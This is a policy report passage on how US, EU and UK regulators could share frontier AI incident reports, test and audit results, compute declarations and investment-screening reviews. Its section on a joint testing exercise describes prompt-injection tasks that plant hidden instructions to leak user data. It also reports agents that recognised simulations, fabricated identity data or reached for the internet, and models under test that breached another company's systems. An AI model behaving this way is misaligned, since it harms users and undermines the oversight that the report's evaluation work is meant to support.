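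Christoph also wants the European standards to cite their international counterparts, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. A company that already follows the NIST framework could then see which European requirements it still has to meet.

### Keeping shared filings confidential

A common form would share sensitive information more widely. In the hospital example, five offices would receive an account of the attack, possibly before the developer had fixed the weakness the intruders used. A leak from any of them could help another attacker. The form's core facts should therefore leave out technical details, which regulators could inspect at the developer's premises if they need them.

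All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions for information that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will see only anonymised totals in yearly reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A shared incident number would also help here, because without one, anyone adding up the three states' figures could count the hospital attack three times.

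Like California's law, the Illinois Act does not mention sharing incident reports with foreign regulators. New York's law is broader. The State Senate's text lets the state's AI office share reports at its discretion with "other governmental entities", a term that could include the EU's AI Office. The reports would remain exempt from New York's public records law, but New York could not control how European law treated the copies.

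The states could also share reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This would suit New York because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. European regulators are not on that platform, so for transatlantic reports it would be easier for developers to send each regulator a copy. Developers would then know who held the information, and no regulator would need legal authority to pass it on.

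### Preventing a race to the weakest filing

Shared filings can raise or lower standards, depending on whether developers must satisfy every regulator or can choose one. A developer that must satisfy all four rules with a single form will work to the shortest deadline and the longest list of required information. If it can choose which rule to follow, it will probably choose the easiest. New York's 72-hour deadline would in practice become 15 days if the state accepted reports that met California's rules.

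The state clauses guard against this by requiring federal standards to be substantially equivalent or stricter, but "substantially" leaves room for political pressure. State officials might accept a weak federal standard to avoid losing federal funds. A federal agency could also weaken its guidance after a state recognises it. California and New York would then have to revoke their recognition, but developers could rely on the weaker text until then.

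States could reduce this danger by recognising a dated version of a federal standard, so that they would have to decide again whether to recognise any later version. They could also compare standards one duty at a time. If they judged only the whole standard, a federal rule with strict audits but a 30-day reporting deadline might pass as equivalent, and a state could wait a month to hear about an attack that its own law requires developers to report within three days.

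## How can one regulator rely on another's tests and audits?

A regulator may need to verify how much compute a developer used, whether the developer kept its safety promises, and what its model can do. Compute should be the easiest to verify across borders, because regulators can calculate it from records. An audit of a developer's conduct is useful abroad only if the auditor applied rules that the foreign regulator cares about. Capability tests are the hardest to reuse, because results depend on the tester's settings and skill, and governments have very different rights to examine models.

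### Who can test a model, and with what access

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. By June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to assess their models' capabilities and national security implications before release, according to CSIS. A developer without an agreement has no duty to let CAISI test its models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on developers' consent, because it has no regulation to enforce.

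The EU's AI Office can compel developers to give it access to their models. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the AI Act, if the information the office has already demanded is not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

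In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how deep that access goes. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can set a minimum connection speed so that the developer can't frustrate the tests by slowing the model down. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, because the developer could otherwise learn the test questions and train the next version on them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

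These arrangements could complement each other. CAISI gets access to some models before their public release, but only with the developer's permission. The AI Office can examine a model against the developer's wishes, unless an American export order prevents it. A warning from CAISI could help the AI Office decide what to examine, and the AI Office could obtain evidence that CAISI has no power to demand.

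The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, and these could include a foreign institute or an experienced private evaluator. When assessing an expert's independence, it must take into account any contract between the expert and an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. CAISI's testing agreements might count as such contracts, and private evaluators often work directly for developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude these experts, but the Commission is likely to have to question the independence of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

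### What the institutes have tested together

Government testers compare their methods through an international network founded in 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: the US, Canada, the UK, France, the EU, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the members changed the network's mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members develop methods together but do not approve models.

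The network held its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, whose results came out in July 2025, tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks using software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

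Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. A third group was too vague for the agent to carry out safely without first asking a question. Human annotators and two other AI models judged whether the agent had acted safely.

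The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46 per cent. The smaller one passed between 14 and 35 per cent and averaged about 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, the best results reached about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough.

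The judges' disagreements matter more for mutual reliance. The better AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans recorded a failure, but some AI judges passed the agent because it had not finished the task. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A regulator that receives only a pass rate from abroad can't tell how such cases were judged.

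Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a model's true pass rate is 46 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on 156 tasks is 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or about 8 percentage points either way. Two institutes that each wrote 156 comparable tasks could test the same model and report 41 and 51 per cent, with neither making a mistake.

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity, and ran the tests with Australia and the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's part. The testers used two sets of puzzles, Intercode (79 puzzles) and Cybench (40 harder ones), in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. Two openly available models, E and F, normally had ten attempts at each puzzle. After a common baseline run, each institute changed different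 settings to see how the scores changed.

| What the testers varied or examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Set of puzzles | Model E averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench; Model F averaged 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; Model F's hardly changed |
| Repeated attempts | Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others; Model F did so on 45 |
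| Computing budget | Doubling it gave almost no benefit |
| Wording of the instructions | No significant effect overall |
| Faults in the test environment | One puzzle named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail |

The choice of puzzles had the greatest effect. Model E might have been called a capable hacker by an institute that used only Intercode, but one that used only Cybench would have found it weak. A regulator can't simply adjust a foreign score to match its own settings, because a change in temperature doesn't affect every model the same way. A higher temperature hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's, and South Korea found no significant difference when it varied the temperature of the larger model in the fraud and leakage tests.

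These figures don't measure how far two institutes would disagree about the same model, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone and the cybersecurity testers deliberately changed different settings. To decide how much to trust each other, regulators would need several institutes to test one model separately, each with its own methods, and then compare their scores. If the scores agreed closely, one institute's test could replace another's; otherwise, the comparison would at least show which differences in method were responsible.

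Institutes already share test software. The cybersecurity testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written, even though the United States is not listed among the exercise's participants. Sharing software requires much less trust than accepting results, because each institute can inspect the code and run the tests itself.

### Audits of a company's conduct

Illinois's annual audit and the EU Code's external evaluation both involve outsiders, but they examine different things. The table is based on the Illinois Act and on the summary of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

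| | Illinois audit | External evaluation under the EU's Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Whether the company met the Act's framework and disclosure duties, and how good its internal controls are | The systemic risks of a particular model |
| Who may do it | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety | Independent evaluators with relevant academic or professional expertise |
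| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards |
| Exceptions | None for large developers | The model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts |

A developer's safety framework might promise to give a model three attempts at each dangerous task. An Illinois auditor would check that the developer allowed three attempts and reported the results honestly. An external evaluator might object that three attempts are far too few. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a weak test, or fail it for missing a deadline even though its model was safe. The AI Office could use an Illinois audit as evidence that a developer follows its own procedures, but not as a substitute for evaluating the model.

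The Illinois rules on independence are fairly strict. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest and describe the methods in the report, which the lead auditor signs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. However, the Illinois General Assembly's text lets the developer choose the auditor and doesn't specify whether earlier consulting work counts as a financial interest.

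The Code's two exceptions could be generous. The first lets a developer compare a model with an earlier one, which works only if the earlier evaluation was sound and the two models are alike. The second applies when suitable evaluators are unavailable, which may often happen if several developers release models in the same month and compete for the same few experts. The AI Office could limit the second exception by publishing a list of qualified evaluators, so that a developer would have to explain why none of them was suitable.

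Evaluators also need enough time and access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. A foreign regulator should therefore ask what the evaluators were allowed to do before it relies on their conclusions. Evaluators who could only type questions into a finished product may have missed abilities that the product's safeguards were hiding.

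Most American legislators have so far declined to require outside checks. CSIS reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included third-party evaluation, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both states now ask developers only whether and how they used third parties. On the American side, a transatlantic arrangement based on audits would therefore begin with Illinois alone, unless Michigan passes its bill or Congress adopts the audit requirement in the draft Great American AI Act.

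### Who checks the auditors?

An accreditation body examines whether an auditor or laboratory is competent and keeps checking after approving it. Regulators rely on accreditation when they can't inspect every auditor themselves, and the 1998 product-testing agreement depended on a similar system. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Illinois requires auditors to show competence but sets up no body to confirm it. It also requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants developed for financial statements and which contain little about dangerous capabilities. The 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half from the bill's passage to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

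The AI Act allows the EU to accept foreign assessors. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, the EU may authorise bodies in countries with which it has an agreement to do the work of its own notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale. The foreign bodies must meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* links this to the EU's trade commitments and favours mutual recognition of assessment results.

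Article 39 would not help an Illinois auditor, though. It is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and notified bodies have no role in supervising general-purpose models. Even if the EU extended it to frontier models, the United States would first have to conclude an agreement with the EU, and Illinois can't do that on its own.

Regulators could start without a treaty. The Commission may set up a standing list of independent experts, selected through an open call. Illinois could treat a place on that list as evidence of competence, and the Commission could give weight to audit experience in Illinois when it chooses experts. Each side would keep its own procedure, and neither would have to accept the other's conclusions.

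The way auditors are paid could undermine this plan. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays the auditor, and the Commission has to consider recent contracts of this kind when it judges whether an expert is independent. An audit firm might therefore have to choose between working for developers and working for the Commission, and there are too few firms for either. The same firm could more easily do both if developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors.

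### Records that could support a compute declaration

A developer that declares its training compute is reporting on its own work, and it has a reason to report a low figure if the total is close to a threshold. To check the figure, a regulator would need records that come from different sources and that a developer would find hard to falsify together:

- **Training settings**, which give the number of parameters and tokens and so allow a regulator to calculate the total by formula.
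- **Job logs** from the computing cluster, which record how many chips worked on each task and for how long.
- **Invoices** from a cloud company, or electricity bills if the developer owns the data centre.
- **Saved copies of the model** from different stages of training, whose dates should match the logs.

Electricity bills are a useful check on how much computing a developer declares, because an outside company issues them. At half their top speed, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 99 days to perform 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster draws 35 megawatts and uses about 83 gigawatt-hours over the 99 days. If the developer declared only a third of the operations, training at that speed would account for about 28 gigawatt-hours, and the developer would have to explain the other 55.

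It might have a good explanation. The chips could have spent two months answering customers' questions, running safety tests or training a different model, and the electricity bill would look much the same. The job logs should show which. Neither record is enough alone, because a developer can edit its own logs and a bill doesn't show what the chips were computing.

An auditor could examine all these records at the developer's premises and sign a single itemised statement for all regulators. The auditor would not have to reveal the model's size or the amount of training data, which developers often treat as trade secrets. The statement should list integer operations as well as floating-point ones, because Illinois counts both.

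The Illinois audit can't do this job in its present form, because it applies only to companies that already count as large frontier developers. A company that wrongly placed its only large model below the threshold would never hire an auditor. The AI Office is in a better position. It can demand information about how a developer trained a model and fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It could ask for the signed statement whenever a declared figure fell just below the line. (Checks on where chips are located serve export control and would not show how many operations a model took to train.)

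### Too few staff

A regulator with few experts has the most to gain from foreign tests but is the least able to judge their quality. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, they praised UK AISI for hiring experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. UK AISI had approached candidates directly, paid much more than government usually does and shortened its recruitment process. The chairs feared that the AI Office would lose such experts to institutes like UK AISI.

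The AI Office can buy some of the help it needs. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for technical assistance with monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Contractors can run tests, but the AI Office still needs its own staff to decide which tests to order and whether to trust the results. EASA's experience with the Boeing 737 MAX shows why an authority should keep the ability to repeat a partner's work.

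Unequal staffing also makes reliance one-sided. In the third joint exercise, Singapore prepared and ran most of the fraud and leakage tests, while other members annotated results in one to three languages. Kenya also contributed ten fraud tasks. This was a sensible way to share the work, but if a few well-staffed institutes did all the testing for the network, the others would in effect adopt their choice of which risks to test as well as their results.

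### Trade secrets and classified findings

Trade secret protections limit how much evidence leaves a developer's premises. An Illinois developer may require auditors to read documents on site and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. It may also redact the audit report before sending it to the state. The Act exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, which implies that officials will sometimes hold them, but it does not entitle officials to a copy. A foreign regulator that relied on Illinois's supervision could therefore be relying on evidence that Illinois officials had never seen.

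The Commission has more access but can't freely share what it learns. Article 78 of the AI Act lets it exchange confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. California's Attorney General might qualify, but it is less clear that CAISI and UK AISI would, because they are testing institutes without regulatory powers. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent to sharing, perhaps in return for fewer repeated tests.

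Classified findings are harder to use because EU law gives developers the right to see the evidence against them. Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to give the developer every document that its preliminary findings mention, with the confidential parts redacted. It normally also has to let a few named outside lawyers and technical experts chosen by the developer read the whole file unredacted. It can withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances. The US National Security Agency is unlikely to share a classified test result on these terms.

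American officials could more easily give the AI Office a private warning, though it would still have to run its own test.

### Results that expire

Developers often update their models and tools, so test results soon become outdated. The EU's Code allows signatories to reuse earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate", but people could disagree about when an assessment is too old.

Regulators that accept foreign test and audit results could agree on when those results expire. A result might expire after six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or greatly increases the computing power used for each answer. The developer would have to report any such change to every regulator that relied on the result. Short validity periods are safer but reduce the savings from sharing results, because a result may expire before a second regulator has finished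 reviewing it.

Tests can also become less reliable over time. Seah and colleagues took most of their fraud and leakage tasks from public collections, which developers may include in their training data, deliberately or not. A model can then score well because it was trained on the answers. Secret tests stay reliable for longer, but a foreign regulator can't check a test that it isn't allowed to see. Institutes could partly solve this by sharing their secret tasks with one another and publishing only examples. They would all need the same security rules, because a leak from one institute would make the test unreliable for all.

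### The gap before release

Most of these checks happen just before a model reaches customers, but a model can cause harm earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the breach in September when he called on the industry to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

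A review before release would have come too late to prevent this, because the testing caused the damage. CAISI's agreements let it examine a developer's models before the public can use them, but they don't give it authority over the developer's own experiments. Signatories to the EU's Code promise to assess risks throughout development, but they can use lighter tests until the full assessment, which they must complete before putting the model on the market.

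The state laws might not require a report. Under the Illinois Act, which was not yet in force, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack by a model counts if it causes harm on the scale the state uses to define catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its own developer counts if it greatly increases catastrophic risk. The Act would not require the developer to report a breach of another company's systems that met none of these conditions, although the developer might mention it in its quarterly summary of risks from internal use.

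In the fraud and leakage half of the joint exercise, the testers avoided this danger by using only simulated tools, so an agent could not send real money or expose real data, but this made the tests less realistic. In English alone, the testers found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. One agent produced false personal data for an identity application while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. A model that detects a simulation may behave differently outside it, so testers have good reason to make their environments more realistic, but mistakes then have more serious consequences. In the cybersecurity half, agents already had working command-line tools inside software containers, and some tried to fetch files from the internet.

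Regulators that rely on each other's tests should therefore also agree on how testers contain a model. They could require an outside check of the test environment before a developer runs the most dangerous experiments. They could also ask developers to report any escape to all the regulators, even if no one was hurt. These reports would be easy to add to a common incident form and would warn other developers using a similar set-up.

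Amodei proposed a more direct remedy when he committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside teams with desks, badges and company laptops. They would have nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk staff and be free to publish what they found. Such a team could notice a badly contained experiment before it started. But the promise covers only Anthropic, which could presumably withdraw it, and a regulator would have no right to the team's notes. The arrangement would be more useful to foreign regulators if a public body approved the evaluators and they reported serious problems directly to that body.

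Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety. A waiver would help with containment, since a company that finds a flaw in its test environment may hesitate to discuss it with rivals that use the same software.

Finland and Norway have proposed a monitoring body, which could pool testers that small countries can't afford on their own and run a test once for several governments. It would still need legal access to the developers' offices. The Commission could grant this by appointing the body's staff as independent experts, or the developers could grant it by signing agreements like CAISI's. Without either, the body would have to work from published documents and whatever its members were allowed to share.

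## How can investment screening be joined up?

Governments can share warnings about investors, align their timetables and impose compatible conditions, while each still makes its own decision. The United States already relaxes its rules for investors from four countries whose screening it trusts, but none of the four is in the EU.

### How the United States screens foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American companies. It can examine any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Under the US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), it can also examine smaller stakes in sensitive businesses if they give the investor certain rights, access to information or a part in important decisions.

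Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Investors must file for some deals involving critical technologies, and generally also when a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of the investor and the investor acquires at least 25 per cent of the target business. Many investors file without having to, because CFIUS will not normally reopen a deal it has cleared.

CFIUS describes the process in its annual report for 2025:

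1. The parties can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review or tell the parties that it can't decide from the declaration.
2. If the parties send a full notice, at the start or after a declaration, CFIUS has 45 days to review it.
3. CFIUS can then investigate for up to 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
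4. If conditions can't remove the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

A full notice can therefore take up to 120 days from the day CFIUS accepts it.

### Excepted states and known investors

The US recognizes four countries as "excepted foreign states", Australia, Canada and the UK since February 2020 and New Zealand since January 2022. Investors with close enough ties to one of them are exempt from mandatory filings. CFIUS does not review their non-controlling stakes, but it can still review a deal that would give them control.

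To keep this status, a country must pass a test of its own screening system. CFIUS's *Determination Regarding Excepted Foreign States* found that each of Australia and Canada has "established and is effectively utilizing a robust process" for analysing foreign investments and co-ordinating with the United States. The factors CFIUS considers include whether the country can block or unwind deals, whether it identifies the ultimate owners, how well it enforces its conditions, and whether it can exchange sensitive information with Washington.

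This is in effect an equivalence decision, and US Treasury's *§ 800.1001* allows CFIUS to rescind it. CFIUS also gave the first countries time to prepare. According to US Treasury, they had excepted status for three years, until February 2023, before they needed a positive finding to keep it. A regulator of AI models could likewise recognise a new foreign regime provisionally, with a fixed date for the full assessment.

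Investors from these countries still file with CFIUS despite the exception. Canadian investors took part in 43 notices between 2023 and 2025 and British investors in 35, presumably because many were buying control or wanted the certainty of a clearance.

The Treasury is also preparing a fast track, the Known Investor Program, which assesses investors instead of countries. CFIUS would collect detailed information about frequent investors before they have a deal to file. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the proposed criteria cover an investor's record with CFIUS and any ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries". State-owned funds from allied countries could qualify, according to Pillsbury. The programme was still a pilot in September, when a Treasury official expected it to open early in 2027 (The National's *US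 expects to roll out fast track foreign investment programme* (2026)).

Screening investors can catch risks that a list of friendly countries would miss, because a company registered in a friendly country can have owners elsewhere. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German pharmaceutical firm that wanted to buy another German firm. CFIUS flagged the deal because the target had American operations and the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm.

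### The EU's new screening regulation

The EU adopted a new screening law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386*, on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, the 2019 regulation stays in place. It set up a system for exchanging information but did not oblige every country to screen investments, so an investor could enter the EU market through a country that had no screening.

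From 2028 every member state must require approval before a foreign investor takes an influential stake in certain kinds of company. In semiconductors, these include companies that work on chip design, design software, manufacturing, packaging, production equipment and specialised materials. In AI, they include companies that research or develop either of the following:

- systemic-risk models, or AI systems based on them
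- other general-purpose models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications.

The first AI category could be very wide. Read literally, it covers a start-up that has never trained a model but builds a customer service tool on another company's systemic-risk model. The Commission or the member states may narrow the category in guidance.

The regulation takes its definition of a systemic-risk model from the AI Act, so the Act's compute threshold also affects investment screening. If the Commission raised that threshold to reduce paperwork for developers, some foreign investors might no longer need approval to buy into European AI companies. The officials who review the threshold should therefore consult the screening authorities first.

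Each country must decide within 45 days of a complete filing whether a deal needs an in-depth investigation. If a foreign government controls the investor and the target is in one of the mandatory sectors, the country must notify the Commission and the other member states within 15 days of the filing. The other member states can comment, and the Commission can issue an opinion. The host country must give these views "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it makes the final decision. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* predicts that substantial differences between countries will remain.

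The regulation also forbids screening rules that discriminate between countries outside the EU. A member state could try to join the American list of excepted states, but it probably could not exempt American investors in return.

### The UK's National Security and Investment Act

The UK screens deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer must notify the government before its stake in a company crosses 25, 50 or 75 per cent, if the company carries out certain activities in the UK in one of the listed sensitive sectors, which include AI.

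Ministers can also "call in" a smaller stake if it gives the buyer material influence over the company's policy. They can normally do so for up to five years after the deal, so buyers sometimes notify voluntarily to remove the uncertainty. The target can be a foreign company if it has activities in the UK or supplies customers there.

The government has 30 working days to decide whether to call in a notified deal. A full assessment takes up to 30 more. Ministers can extend it by 45 and can agree a further extension with the buyer.

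### Outbound screening

The US Treasury has restricted some American investments in Chinese technology since 2 January 2025. It bans the riskiest deals and requires investors to report others after they close, as Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains. For AI, the category depends partly on the intended use of the system and partly on training compute:

| Training compute of the Chinese company's AI system | Rule for the American investor |
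|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | Notify the Treasury |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, using mainly biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| More than 10²⁵ operations, using any data | Prohibited |

If a Chinese start-up is training a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, an American fund can buy a stake but has to report it. If the start-up uses the same amount of computing to train a model on DNA sequences, the fund can't invest. Systems trained with less computing can still fall under the rules because of their use. For example, the US Treasury bans investment in systems intended for military use, however much computing they use.

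Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act extends it to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (while the Maduro regime lasts), according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The Act also adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the current ones apply until then (Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

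The US Treasury proposed its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) on 22 October 2026, with public comments due by 7 December. The proposal would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). If the final rule keeps this ban, compute thresholds will matter much less for investments in China. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the prohibitions as uncharacteristically broad for an administration otherwise relaxed about technology controls.

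The current American rules provide for a second equivalence decision. The Treasury can exempt certain transactions involving another country if that country is addressing, or about to address, the security risks of outbound investment, and if its measures are likely to deal adequately with the risks of that type of transaction. For instance, an American investor in a Japanese fund might not need American clearance for the fund's Chinese deals if Japan screened them well enough. The Treasury does not appear to have exempted any country so far, and the final COINS Act regulations could change this exemption.

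European countries would struggle to qualify. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad since 2021 in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies. It asked for final reports by the end of June 2026. The recommendation was not binding and does not appear to have led to an EU law on outbound screening.

This gap weakens the American rules, because a Chinese AI company that can't raise money in California may be able to raise it in Paris, though it might miss the advice and contacts of an experienced American investor. The partners therefore have good reason to adopt closely matching prohibitions on outbound investment, as they do with export controls. They don't have such reason to match their inbound screening, because each country is protecting its own companies.

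### One acquisition, three reviews

Suppose that in March 2028 a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund agrees to buy 15 per cent of an AI company based in an EU country. The company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It has a research subsidiary in California and 40 engineers in London. The fund would get a seat on the board and regular briefings on the company's technology, including the subsidiary's work.

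CFIUS would probably know this kind of investor well. Investors from the United Arab Emirates took part in 61 notices between 2023 and 2025, more than investors from any other country except China.

| | EU host country | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fund have to file? | Yes, if 15% reaches the national threshold | Only if the subsidiary has critical technology that would need an export licence for the fund | No, but ministers could call the deal in |
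| First stage | 45 days | 30 days for a declaration or 45 for a notice | 30 working days |
| Later stages | In-depth investigation, with no common time limit | Up to 60 more days, then 15 for the president | Up to 75 more working days, or longer by agreement |
| Who decides | National government | CFIUS or the president | Ministers |
| With whom can it share the file? | The Commission and other EU countries; others if whoever supplied the information agrees | Allied governments, if national security requires it; anyone the parties agree to | Foreign public authorities, for purposes including national security |

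The European filing is the least certain, because member states may set their own thresholds for voting rights. The same 15 per cent stake could need approval in one country but not in another. Investing through a holding company in Luxembourg would not help the fund avoid screening, because the new regulation also covers EU subsidiaries that foreign investors control.

In the United States, the fund's government ownership would not trigger a mandatory filing, because its 15 per cent stake is below the 25 per cent threshold. However, the board seat and technical briefings could give CFIUS jurisdiction, so it would be sensible for the fund to file anyway. In the UK, a 15 per cent stake with a board seat might amount to material influence.

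If all three authorities accepted the filings on the same day, the reviews would run as follows:

- **By day 15**, the host country tells the Commission and the other member states about the deal, because a foreign government controls the fund.
- **By day 35**, the other member states send any comments, unless they asked for more information.
- **Around day 42**, the UK decides whether to call the deal in.
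- **By day 45**, the Commission gives any opinion, again assuming it asked for nothing more. The host country and CFIUS finish their first stage on the same day.

The first stages therefore already line up almost exactly, but the later ones do not. CFIUS and the president would have to finish by day 120, but a British assessment could continue until about day 147 even without an agreed extension. The European country could take longer still, depending on its national law.

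None of the three governments would use outbound screening here, because the money is going into a European company. But the American outbound rules would apply if the company later used its Californian subsidiary to invest in a Chinese AI laboratory.

### How many deals are delayed?

Most foreign investors get approval fairly quickly, but official time limits can be misleading. CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, down from 440 in 2022, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. It cleared 67 per cent of deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when a lack of government funding stopped the clock.

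The other cases can last much longer. CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 full notices it received in 2025. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, usually because they needed more time to consider the committee's conditions. Refiling restarts the review period. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calculates that the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025.

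A deal that used the full 90 days, then restarted and used them again, would take six months, or more than seven if it was under review during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. The short declaration can also cause delay. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations but asked for a full notice in 36 cases, after the parties had already spent a month on the declaration.

The president prohibited only two of the deals notified in 2025, and CFIUS cleared 15 under agreements that limited the risk. For most investors, the time spent negotiating conditions is therefore a bigger problem than the chance of refusal, and it is also easier for the authorities to reduce.

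### What the authorities could align

Information about the investor is the easiest place to start. All three authorities need to know who owns the fund, where its money comes from and who appoints its directors. They could accept a common form for these facts, with separate annexes on the target. The new EU regulation already requires a standard form for notifications between member states, which the Commission must finish by January 2028. The American fast track will need something similar, so officials have a chance to make the two forms compatible before either is in routine use.

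A common form would be more useful if it recorded the facts behind each legal definition. Suppose a government owns 40 per cent of a fund but has the right to appoint most of its directors. The government may well control the fund under the EU regulation, but its holding would generally fall below the 49 per cent threshold in the American test for mandatory filing. If the form gives both the percentage and the appointment rights, the authorities need not agree on what counts as state control.

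Definitions of the target company are harder to align. The EU's AI category follows the AI Act, the US definition of critical technology relies largely on export control lists, and the UK has its own list of sectors. Each government chose its definition to fit its other laws. A published comparison of the three would help investors more than a long negotiation over a common text.

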